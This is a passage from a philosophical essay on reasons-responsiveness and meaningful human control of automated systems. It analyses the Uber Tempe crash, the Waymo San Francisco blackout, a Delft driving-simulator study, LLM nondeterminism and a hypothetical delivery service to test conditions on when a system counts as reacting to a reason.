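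3. The reason reaches a person or component that can change the action.
4. That person or component has the authority to change it.
5. The action changes in time.

In the closed street, the operator read and understood the notice, but she had no authority to use the depot command that would have let her stop the vehicle. The software could have turned the vehicle round, but it never received word of the closure. The company could have kept the hose clear either by sending closure notices straight to the route planner or by letting operators stop a vehicle whenever they saw a reason to.

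### Where recognition ends

Receptivity includes registering a reason and seeing its relevance, while reactivity includes having the authority to act and acting in time. The handover between them is harder to classify because it has no clear counterpart in a single person. When Matilda hears about her mother's accident, for example, she doesn't have to pass the news to someone else for it to be acted on.

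| Step | How the delivery service might fail | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the reason | The notice lands in a spam folder | Receptivity |
| Seeing its bearing | The operator thinks the notice is about another street | Receptivity |
| Reaching whoever can act | The notice stays on her screen and never gets to the software | Reactivity, if her recognition counts as the service's |
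| Authority | She may stop a vehicle only on request | Reactivity |
| Timing | The vehicle turns round after it has stopped on the hose | Reactivity |

The restated condition for systems requires only that some part of the system recognise the reason, so a failed handover counts as a failure of reactivity. Classifying it this way also helps identify the right repair. A company that mistook the failed handover for a failure of recognition might send the operator on a course about reading closure notices, even though she already reads them well.

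After each handover, the recipient also has to recognise the reason again, by noticing the message and understanding why it matters. In the override, the operator failed to recognise a reason that the software had already recognised, so her mistake was a failure of her own receptivity and of the service's reactivity. The case of the school bus in Austin is less clear. Waymo's software asked the remote agent whether there was a bus with active signals, so perhaps no part of the system had yet recognised the reason to wait. If so, the agent's wrong answer was a failure of receptivity for the system too.

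How many handovers a system needs depends on where its designers put people. In robot-assisted surgery, as Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, explains, the robot usually copies the movements of the surgeon's hands, so the person who notices a bleed also moves the instrument. Calvert also describes three policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for autonomous weapons in 2020:

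- Under boxed autonomy, a person confines the system to a limited setting beforehand. She has to foresee the reasons that will come up there.
- Under denied autonomy, a person controls every critical event. The machine has to get word to her each time and wait.
- Under supervised autonomy, a person watches constantly and intervenes when necessary. She has to notice trouble for herself.

### Six seconds in Tempe

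Uber relied on supervision when it tested driverless cars in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test vehicles struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, which was still in development. An operator sat in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software registered:

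| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the path |
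| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the path; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Software sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The software detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash but did not recognise her as a reason to brake until 1.2 seconds before it. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It then assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

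Uber had restricted how the software could respond once it recognised the danger. The company worried that false alarms would make its vehicles brake violently for no reason. It therefore had the software suppress its response for one second whenever avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or too abrupt a change in deceleration. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over, but the software did not alert her that the second had begun. After the second, it braked up to its limits only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

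Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

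That left the operator, whom Uber required to watch the road and the software, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take control in an emergency. But her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34 percent of the time the SUV was moving on public roads looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only after it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time.

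The SUV slowed from nearly 45 mph to about 40 in the last four seconds before the alert because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next junction, not because it was reacting to the woman.

People at Uber had known for some time that pedestrians cross mid-block. Uber's vehicles had covered this route about 50,000 times, operators said they occasionally met such pedestrians, and their training had prepared them for these encounters. But Uber did not design the software to expect pedestrians mid-block. It relied on operators to deal with the danger, yet it removed the second operator from each vehicle and rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown whether the remaining operator was watching the road.

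### Was the Tempe system weakly reactive?

If reacting to any sufficient reason is enough, both the software and the operator were clearly reactive. The software stopped at red lights and slowed for traffic. About 19 minutes before the crash, it alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. So she could react to a reason she noticed, even with a programme streaming on her phone.

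The answer is still yes if the reason must be a person crossing the road, because the same mechanism could have responded to one in either of two scenarios. Without the bicycle, the woman might have been easier to classify. If the software had consistently taken her for a pedestrian, it could have predicted her path and slowed the car before there was an emergency. Or she might have stepped out while the operator was looking up. The operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and between those glances she could have seen someone and braked.

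Once the software recognised the danger as an imminent collision, it had almost no ability to react to it. An emergency already required harder or more abrupt braking than the software was allowed to use, and one second later, if the person was still in the way, avoiding her would normally require even more. The software could brake hard enough to prevent the collision only if the danger had eased in the meantime. Otherwise, preventing it depended on the operator, who received no alert until that second was over.

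The software adjusted speed smoothly for mild reasons but held back when a reason became urgent. Fred, the agoraphobic who would leave his house only for a fire, has the opposite fault.

In a simulation of the crash, a vehicle running Uber's software from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The new software, like the Volvo's disabled automatic braking, was not part of the mechanism that drove into her, so the simulation is no evidence that the old mechanism was weakly reactive. It is better evidence about Uber than about the mechanism. After the crash, the company changed the frequency of its own radars so that the Volvo's warning and braking could stay on, which suggests that it could have removed at least that obstacle beforehand.

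An earlier alert might also have helped. According to the NTSB, the SUV could have stopped before reaching the woman if the operator had braked fully within 3.5 seconds of the software first detecting the woman. If an alert had sounded at that first detection and the operator had again needed three seconds to respond, she would have had half a second to spare. But the software classified the woman as a vehicle outside its path, and an alert for every such object would have sounded so often that the operator would probably have learned to ignore it. For a good handover to the operator, the software would first have had to identify the woman as relevant to its route.

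The system was therefore weakly reactive on any reading that lets us vary when and how the woman appeared. Neither Uber nor the operator can claim that it was unable to react to a pedestrian. The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Weak reactivity is compatible with both findings, but checking for it would not have shown Uber that anything needed fixing.

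### Waiting for an answer in San Francisco

Waymo's vehicles request help while they still have time to wait for it, but this works only if somebody is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) explains that its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding and wait until an agent responds.

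This caused little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume and the agents took longer to answer, leaving some vehicles standing at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It had begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities, so this doesn't count as an early reaction to the trouble on the streets.

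Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96 percent of these, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. The local transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with vehicles. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the number of vehicles waiting for an agent cannot be determined from the total. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also confirms that a backlog of requests delayed responses and added to congestion.

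Some of the consequences resembled those for the fire brigade in the delivery example. At least three vehicles obstructed emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports, and in at least one case emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold. The firefighters and dispatchers understood why the vehicles should move, but they could not convey the reason to anyone who could move them.

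A queue can produce such delays without anybody making a mistake. Suppose one operator at the delivery service needs a minute to deal with each request for help. If one request arrives every two minutes, no vehicle waits. If two requests arrive every minute for half an hour, the operator receives 60 and deals with 30, so the last vehicle to ask waits about another half an hour.

If requests arrive at a rate *a* and operators can handle them at a lower rate *h*, the backlog after a time *t* is (*a* − *h*)*t*, and a new request has to wait (*a* − *h*)*t*/*h*. A test with a single vehicle would never reveal this delay. Each vehicle's ability to react depends on how many other vehicles are sending requests at the same time, so it can't be determined from the vehicle and the operator alone.

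Answering requests in the order they arrive may not be enough either. According to Stanford CIS, a law-school centre on internet policy, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so someone might have had to free particular vehicles first. An agent could give a vehicle permission to go, but it still could not move if the one in front was waiting for an answer to its own request.

If we hold Waymo's software, staffing and rules fixed and let the number of requests vary, its system was weakly reactive throughout. With fewer requests, the vehicles would have received answers sooner, as they did earlier that day. If we also hold the peak demand fixed, many vehicles still reacted, but too late to help anyone stuck behind them. It is more natural to treat demand as a circumstance and staffing as part of the mechanism, but a company shouldn't get much credit for a capacity that disappears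 when a whole district needs it.

The robotics researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account partly supports this, since the company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should improve its receptivity by helping staff recognise such a problem sooner. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which helps vehicles there to react by removing some of the handovers in which they ask for confirmation.

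### Steering away from a motorcycle

How authority is arranged can also affect how quickly people react when they are already at the wheel. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. All were from Delft University of Technology's student and research community. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane road, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles came the other way. The participants could steer but not brake or accelerate.

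After one trial of manual driving, each participant completed eight trials with automated steering, four in each of two modes:

- In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel at the same time, so she could feel what the automation was doing and correct it continuously.
- In traded control, only one of them steered. The driver gained full authority by turning the wheel with enough force, and the automation began to take it back once she had eased off for more than a second.

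In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit him if the driver had not intervened. The researchers measured how soon the driver responded, how hard she steered and how close in time the car came to a collision. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 10, among other things, how much control they had, how responsible they felt and whether the car had understood their intentions.

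Drivers reacted sooner under shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and kept a larger margin before a possible collision. They also intervened more often but with lower peak force. It is unclear how much of the faster reaction came from recognising the danger sooner. For shared control, the researchers counted a response when the driver's force on the wheel opposed the automation's. A driver who was merely holding the wheel steady might therefore have seemed to react as soon as the car began to swerve, before she noticed the motorcyclist.

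The ratings were a poor guide to behaviour. The data supported only one of 15 predicted links between a rating and a measurement. The more drivers and the automation pulled against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them, although it was following a recorded path and did not understand any of them. Drivers who reacted later tended to report more control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected. They suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. If so, asking operators whether they feel in control is an unreliable test of whether they can react in time.

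The researchers regard these results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about drivers. The participants were also unusually well prepared. They had heard that the automation might cause collisions, and it failed in every automated trial, each less than two minutes long. The operator in Tempe, by contrast, had completed her route 73 times. In its review of earlier research, the NTSB says that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and worse when failures are rare. People overseeing a reliable system may therefore correct its mistakes less often than tests with frequent failures suggest.

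### What an average can show

Weak reactivity requires only one possible reaction, so an average success rate above zero establishes it for at least one system in the test, provided that at least one person acted because of the reason in question. It may not establish it for every system, because each driver and her car form a separate one. Suppose 24 drivers each face four failures and together avoid a collision in half of the 96 cases. If every driver avoids two collisions, the test shows that all 24 systems are weakly reactive. If twelve drivers avoid all four and the other twelve avoid none, the average is the same, but the test shows weak reactivity in only twelve systems.

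Average reaction times are also a poor test of the condition. If a danger leaves two seconds to respond and drivers take three on average, the fastest may still react in time. Someone deciding whether to put the system on the road should look at the slowest drivers instead.

Averages are more useful for finding the step at which a system tends to fail. In the Delft experiment, the same people faced the same kind of failure in both modes, so the differences in their behaviour probably had something to do with how they shared authority with the automation. The delivery company could run a similar comparison by showing operators the same closures with and without a stop button. If they recognised the closures equally often in both cases but kept vehicles out only when they had the button, more training in reading notices would waste money.

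A success rate of zero in trials cannot show that a system fails the condition. If 100 operators all let a vehicle drive into a closed street, we can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of such operators would stop it under the same conditions. But even a rate of 1 percent would mean that some of them could, and the rest might respond to a different closure. Examining the rules and the software can be more informative than another hundred trials if it shows that nothing an operator sees can affect the braking.

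## Whether random variation can satisfy the condition

Suppose a hundred vehicles approach closed streets in a trial, and one stops short of the cones. The company might present this as evidence that its service can react to a closure. But a loose connector in the brake controller could also have stopped the vehicle, and would have been just as likely to do so on an open street. If such a fault can satisfy weak reactivity, the condition does not separate systems that can act on a reason from systems that merely behave differently now and then.

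The service can react to other reasons, such as a customer's cancellation, but that may be no evidence that it can react to a closure, which is the ability that matters here.

### A condition that almost everything meets

Let M stand for the operation of the mechanism, R for the presence of a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and D for the system's doing otherwise. In its barest form, weak reactivity requires only that the three can occur together:

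◇(M ∧ R ∧ D)

The diamond means "it is possible that", and ∧ means "and". Now suppose that when the mechanism operates and the reason is present, the system has some chance of doing otherwise, however small:

P(D | M ∧ R) > 0

Anything that has a chance of happening can happen, so the second statement implies the first. Brakes seize, batteries die and software crashes, so almost any vehicle has some chance of stopping at a given closure and therefore satisfies the condition.

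Requiring that somebody recognise the reason doesn't rule out random variation. An operator may read the fire brigade's notice at the moment the connector fails. That scenario contains the same mechanism, a sufficient reason, a person who recognises it and a different action, but her reading has nothing to do with the stop. Requiring more than one scenario, a change that Coates and Swenson find plausible, doesn't rule out random variation either, because a vehicle that stops for no reason at three closures in a hundred does so in many possible scenarios.

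The problem doesn't depend on genuine chance either. Fischer and Ravizza designed their theory to be compatible with determinism, and if determinism is true, the temperature and the bumps in the road may determine exactly when the connector fails. We can still imagine the same closure with a different bump. Noise is variation that doesn't depend on the reasons present, so even a fully determined machine can have a lot of it.

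Coates and Swenson's measure of degrees of reactivity makes the difficulty worse. They look for the possible world most like ours in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise. The more that world resembles ours, the more reactive the agent is. Marcia, who was too depressed to fetch her friend, is not very reactive if it would take a fire or a million dollars to get her out. Taken literally, this measure rates the loose connector as highly reactive, because a world in which it failed a second earlier is almost exactly like ours. Coates and Swenson surely did not intend that, but to avoid it they need a way to distinguish a reaction from an accident.

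### What would happen and what might happen

A stricter condition could require that the vehicle *would* stay out of the street if it were closed. David Lewis gave the standard account of such claims in his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*. Simplifying slightly, he looks at the scenarios in which the street is closed and picks out those most similar to the actual world:

- The vehicle would stay out if it stays out in all of the most similar scenarios.
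- The vehicle might stay out if it stays out in at least one of them.

On this account, "it might stay out" means the same as "it is not the case that it would drive in". Weak reactivity alone is a weaker claim, because it requires the system to react to a reason in only one possible scenario, which need not be among those most similar to the actual one.

Chance makes it hard for a "would" claim to be true. Suppose a vehicle stops at closures with probability 0.03. A scenario in which it stops and one in which it drives on can share their whole history until the connector holds or fails, so neither is clearly more similar to the actual world. Because the vehicle might not stop, it is false that it would stop, so the stricter condition excludes it, as intended.

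But the same reasoning excludes a vehicle that stops at 95 closures in a hundred, since it might fail to stop at any given one. Even a one-in-a-million chance of failure makes "it would stop" false. The philosopher Alan Hájek accepts that most ordinary claims about what would happen are false. Lewis later tried to keep more of these claims true by treating some remarkable and very improbable outcomes as dissimilar to the actual world, but a vehicle missing five closures in a hundred is not remarkable.

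Fischer and Ravizza's final definition is ambiguous between these standards. They write that the agent "would react" to at least one sufficient reason, but add in brackets that this happens in some possible scenario. If we take "would" in Lewis's strict sense, a slightly unreliable system cannot react to any reason. If we instead require only that the reaction happens in some possible scenario, and count any different action as a reaction, the loose connector reacts to closures.

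Nozick's conditionals, which became the tracking condition, are also claims about what would happen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this formulation does not rule out probabilistic AI, and that in practice we may need to set a threshold for how reliably a system must respond. One can make this precise by including the probability in the conditional. "If the street were closed, the vehicle would have a 95 percent chance of staying out" can be exactly true of a vehicle that sometimes enters a closed street.

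A threshold works well for approving vehicles but badly for weak reactivity. Any threshold high enough to exclude all loose connectors would also excuse the landlord who returns deposits only when a tenant threatens to sue, and weak reactivity was meant to avoid excusing him. The connector and the landlord may do the right thing equally often, so we can exclude only the connector by looking at why the different action happens.

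### Where the variation comes from

People are one source of noise in the delivery service. An operator might send a vehicle round a closure on Monday, then see the same picture on Tuesday and let the vehicle through because she is tired. Her colleague might do the opposite. But if the first operator can see on Tuesday that the fire crew is rolling up its hoses, she has a new reason to let the vehicle through, and the change in her decision is not noise.

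Sensor readings also vary from moment to moment. A raindrop on the camera may hide a cone or look like one, so the software finds a gap in one frame and none in the next. Small differences in timing can matter as much. If the route planner confirms a turn just as a closure notice arrives, the route may depend on which message gets through a few milliseconds earlier.

The company might also use a language model to read notices from the fire brigade and extract the names of the closed streets. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually draws one at random, so the same notice can produce different lists. Engineers can reduce this variation by setting the temperature parameter to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable token. It should then give the same answer every time.

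In practice, a language model set to temperature zero often doesn't give the same answer to the same prompt every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common came up only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

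He and colleagues traced the variation to how servers process requests in batches. Batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers, which changes how it rounds them, and a tiny difference in rounding occasionally changes which token is most probable. When they altered the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were the same. A model that reads closure notices could therefore give a different list of streets depending on how many other people were using the same server.

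This result shows that variation can look random to a user and still have a definite cause, which might even be connected with closures. If a large fire led thousands of people to ask the same server for news, its batches would tend to differ on the evenings when the fire brigade was closing streets. The result does not measure how often a model would miss a closure. The first difference in the experiment was between two correct descriptions of one birthplace, whereas a difference between "Mill Street" and "Mill Lane" could send a vehicle onto a hose.

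### Three versions of the service

Three hypothetical versions of the delivery service each have a different fault or improvement. In all three, an operator reads the fire brigade's notices but has no stop button.

In the random version, the loose connector stops the vehicle at the entrance to three streets in every hundred, whether or not they are closed.

The responsive version sends closure notices straight to the route planner, which stops the vehicle at 95 of every 100 closures. The planner misses the other five because the notice arrives too late or in a form it cannot read. False alarms also cause it to stop the vehicle at 3 of every 100 open streets.

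The vehicles in the radio version need a constant link to the operators and stop whenever they lose it. Crews who guard a closure talk to one another by radio, which sometimes breaks the link. The vehicles have no access to the notice.

| Version | Chance of stopping at a closure | Chance of stopping elsewhere | What stops it at a closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.03 | A loose connector |
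| Responsive | 0.95 | 0.03 | Usually, a notice that reaches the route planner |
| Radio | 0.30 | 0.03 | Usually, radio traffic that breaks its link |

The random version will probably stop at a closure sooner or later. The chance that it drives into all of 100 independent closures is 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.05. The chance that it stops at least once is therefore:

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95

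This is also the responsive version's chance of stopping at a single closure, so a careless advertisement might confuse the two. More generally, if a system does otherwise with probability *p* on each occasion, the probability that it does so at least once in *n* independent occasions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This approaches 1 as *n* grows. Even if the connector failed only once in a thousand streets, about 3,000 closures would give the company a 95 percent chance of at least one stop to show the regulator.

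### Making the different action more likely

The random version stops no more often at closures than anywhere else. We could therefore require that the reason raise the probability of the different action:

P(D | M ∧ R) > P(D | M ∧ not-R)

For the random version both sides are 0.03, so it fails. The responsive version passes easily, with 0.95 against 0.03.

This repair requires us to know what the vehicle does at open streets, which a log of successful stops doesn't show. It also requires a fairly large trial. If the company tests the random version at 100 closures and 100 open streets, it should expect about three stops in each group, but the counts will usually differ by chance. In roughly two trials out of five, the vehicle will stop more often at the closures, which an engineer could mistake for evidence that it detects them.

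The two groups must also be alike in other respects. Suppose snow makes the connector fail more often and also leads the council to close steep streets. Over a winter, the random version will stop more often at closed streets than at open ones, even though no closure has ever affected it. The company can correct for this by comparing closed and open streets in the same weather. It would be better to choose at random which streets to close for a test, so that nothing else distinguishes them.

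The radio version passes even the most careful trial of this sort. When the fire brigade closes a street, its crews use their radios, and the vehicle becomes ten times as likely to stop. The closure causes many of these stops, but nobody would say the service has understood that it should stay out.

Raising the probability is also not necessary for a genuine reaction. An old vehicle, for example, might have a camera so oversensitive that the vehicle stops at half of all streets. When it receives a closure notice, its software ignores the camera and looks for the street on a map instead. The map is so out of date that the software finds the right street only 40 percent of the time. A closure therefore lowers the chance of stopping from 0.50 to 0.40. But whenever the vehicle stops at a closure, it stops because the software found the street named in the notice. A condition that required a higher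 probability would exclude this case.

### Doing it for that reason

The obvious fault in the random version is that the vehicle doesn't stop *for* the closure. Weak reactivity already seems to require acting for the reason, but Fischer and Ravizza's wording varies. The early definition of weak reasons-responsiveness that *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* quotes from their 1998 book requires only that the agent recognises a sufficient reason "and the agent does otherwise", not that she does so for that reason. In the definition of strong responsiveness three pages earlier, the agent recognises the reason and "thus" chooses otherwise. The final definition uses the verb "react". Todd and Tognazzini use the words "for that reason" in their restatement and call the clause that contains them crucial.

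Their restatement seems faithful to what Fischer and Ravizza wanted. According to the 1998 book, the agent must display some reactivity to make it plausible that the mechanism has the "executive power" to react to the incentive actually present. If the random version stops, that does not make it plausible that it has this power. Similarly, if Zappa had merely dropped his banjo when Hendrix walked in, this would not have shown that his playing was sensitive to reasons.

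Requiring the agent to act for the reason also distinguishes random variation from responses to eccentric reasons. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who would hold back in only one possible scenario, where a teenager in the café next door is reading the novel *Ham on Rye*. He would hold back because he takes this as a reason not to steal, bizarre as it is. When the connector stops the vehicle, however, the stop is not a response to anything that counts for or against entering the street.

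Whether the requirement excludes the radio version depends on what "for that reason" means. If it means only that the reason caused the action, the radio version satisfies the requirement, since the closure brought the radios that broke the link. The link's failure is also a good reason to stop, because no operator can then help the vehicle, and the company presumably wrote the rule for that purpose. But this makes the stop a reaction to the lost link rather than to the closure. A vehicle has that reason only when its link fails, whether the street is open or closed.

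We might instead require that somebody's recognition of the reason cause the action. This excludes the radio version as described, because the operator has read the notice but her reading it plays no part in breaking the link.

Donald Davidson showed in 1973 why even this is not enough. A climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slacken and the other man falls. His desire and belief would explain letting go on purpose, and they caused him to let go, but he did not do it on purpose. Philosophers call such a route from a reason to an action a deviant causal chain.

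Suppose the delivery service's operator reads that the fire brigade has closed the street because people are trapped in the building. She is so shaken that she spills coffee on the console, which shorts out and breaks the link to the vehicle, and the vehicle stops short of the cones. She recognised a sufficient reason to stop the vehicle, and recognising it caused the stop. But she had no more control over the vehicle than before, and it would have driven past the cones if she hadn't spilled the coffee.

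Davidson despaired of spelling out in general how a reason must cause an action for the person to act for that reason. On a related point, *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) offers a counterexample to Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for guidance control, which the paper takes to mean actually guiding an action. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement. So adding "for that reason" makes weak reactivity require the right thing, but it leaves open how to check whether a system meets that requirement.

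### What the messages say

In the responsive version, the vehicle stops because of what the notice says. In the radio version, the crews' messages have an effect only because they are strong signals on a nearby frequency, and the effect would be the same whatever the crews were discussing. A third repair would therefore require the reason to act through its content, meaning that what some part of the system registers about the closure must make the difference to what the vehicle does.

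We can test this by separating the closure from what usually accompanies it. For instance, the fire brigade could hold a radio exercise in a car park beside an open street, and the water company could close a street with a notice and a row of cones but no radios.

| Circumstances | Random version | Responsive version | Radio version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure and radio traffic | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
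| Closure, no radio traffic | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Radio traffic, no closure | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The radio version stops at the exercise in the car park as often as it does at a real closure, and when the water company closes a street quietly, it does no better than the random version. Like the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, it depends on something that often accompanies the relevant fact. Ordinary driving would hide this fault, because vehicles rarely encounter heavy emergency radio traffic beside an open street.

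The responsive version has the same weakness, but so does any system that finds things out through evidence. If the fire brigade sends a notice about the wrong street, the vehicle will stop at an open street, and if the brigade forgets to send a notice, the vehicle will drive into a closed one. Once we know whether there is a notice, the closure makes no further difference to what the vehicle does, just as it makes none to the radio version once we know about the radio traffic. Similarly, a person who stays at home because the radio says her train is cancelled would also stay at home if the announcer were mistaken.

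The two versions differ in what happens when we change the message and keep the signal as similar as possible. If the notice read "open" instead of "closed", the route planner would let the vehicle through. If the crews exchanged jokes at the same volume and on the same frequency, the radio version would stop just as often. The company could test its language model similarly by changing the street named in a notice while keeping the server load the same, then changing the load while keeping the notice the same. The output should change with the street name but not with the load.

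The spilled coffee is harder to exclude because the content of the notice mattered. The operator would not have been shaken by a notice about a routine drain inspection, and she would not have spilled her coffee. Similarly, Davidson's climber would have kept his grip if he had been thinking about something that did not unnerve him. It is therefore not enough that changing the message can change whether the vehicle stops.

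The response does not depend on the content of the message. Suppose the notice required vehicles already close to the fire to keep moving and leave by the far end. A service that acted on the notice's content would keep the vehicle moving, but the coffee would still stop it. Or suppose the notice closed only the left lane. The responsive version would move to the right, if the company had written its software for such notices. The coffee can only break the link, whatever the notice requires. Christopher Peacocke proposed a test of this kind in 1979. Roughly, he required the details of the action to depend systematically on the details of the intention, and the slackening of the climber's hands does not meet this requirement.

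Awkward cases are still possible, such as one in which a well-meaning outsider intercepts the fire brigade's notices and secretly drives each vehicle accordingly. The vehicles' movements would fit every notice in detail, but it is doubtful that the delivery service itself would be reacting. The outsider isn't part of the service, because the company neither gave her this work nor relies on her. Peacocke faced a similar case in which a neurophysiologist produces a person's movements, but there it is harder to say what counts as part of the person.

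Philosophers lack a complete analysis, but a practical assessment may not need one. An investigator can check what was passed on, and in what form, at each of the five steps from the fire brigade's notice to the changed action. In the responsive version, the record would show a street name reaching the planner and the planner removing that street from the route. In the coffee case, the name reaches the operator, but only a short circuit is passed on from her desk.

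This repair doesn't require the vehicle to react often. If the responsive version's receiver picked up only one notice in a hundred, the vehicle would drive into nearly every closure. But when it did receive a notice, the planner would stop the vehicle because of the notice's content. The random version, which stops at three closures in a hundred, would enter fewer closed streets without reacting to any of the closures.

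### Rare slips

The responsive version drives into five of every hundred road closures. In those cases it fails to react, but the mechanism it acts from could have reacted and usually does. The company therefore cannot claim that its service lacked the capacity to react. This result seems right, but it is harder to accept when the one who fails to react is a person doing her best.

The philosopher Chandra Sripada describes such a person, Fei, in an argument he calls the fallibility paradox. Fei performs a demanding psychological task over a long series of trials and is deeply committed to getting every one right. The processes behind her responses are extremely reliable, so she is responsive to reasons on every trial. But she is human and will inevitably make an occasional error. Sripada argues that reasons-responsiveness theories have to hold her responsible for those errors, though she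 is powerless to prevent them. He therefore objects that the theories hold too many people responsible, whereas most other critics who appeal to slips object that they hold too few.

If Fei hypothetically errs on one trial in 200 and each trial is independent, she has less than a 1 percent chance of completing 1,000 trials without an error. One reply is that she could have avoided each error, even if she couldn't have avoided all of them, because she had a 99.5 percent chance of getting any given trial right. But this doesn't entirely remove the unease, because weak reactivity treats Fei the same as Matilda, who could have tried to leave the dance and didn't. Fei was already trying, and it is hard to say what more she should have done on the trial that went wrong.

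Sripada also considers the reply that a different mechanism operates on the trials that go wrong. If so, Fei's errors do not come from the responsive mechanism, and she is not responsible for them. We could similarly say that the loose connector in the random version of the delivery service is not part of the mechanism, so a scenario in which it stops the vehicle is irrelevant. But a late notice would then also count as a different mechanism, and the company could deny responsibility for all five of the responsive version's failures. If a company may exclude faults from its mechanism whenever they cause harm, it will never be responsible for a fault.

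In a paper summarised on his page *Peer-Reviewed Publications*, the philosopher David Storrs-Fox criticises the view that how fallible a person's ability is depends on the proportion of scenarios in which she fails, among those in which she tries. He argues that all plausible versions of this view are mistaken and introduces a notion of an action's "fragility".

The delivery service gives one reason to be suspicious of proportions, which is that they don't show whether a failure was a slip or an incapacity. To decide that, we need to know what produced the failure. Two fleets could each miss five closures in a hundred. The first misses them because any notice may arrive late. The second never misses a closure with orange cones but always misses one with blue cones, which the police use at 5 percent of closures. When a vehicle from the first fleet drives past blue cones, the notice could have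 come in time and stopped it. When a vehicle from the second fleet does so, nothing in its mechanism could have responded to that closure. The second fleet is like Tony, who could recognise everyone's pain as a reason except his victim's.

The company can also avoid slips more easily than Fei can, because it can install a second receiver. If each receiver misses one notice in twenty and they fail independently, both will miss the same notice only once in 400. The second receiver doesn't help if the fire brigade sends the notice late, because both will miss it. A company that knows about the five failures in a hundred and declines a cheap remedy has chosen to keep having them. It is then more like Matilda than like Fei, even though each failure is an accident.

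### Leaving it to a coin

People sometimes introduce randomness on purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain ownership with the example of someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin. Because she knows the procedure is random, she has to accept that others will hold her accountable for the outcome. The example shows that a person can own a random mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism responds to reasons.

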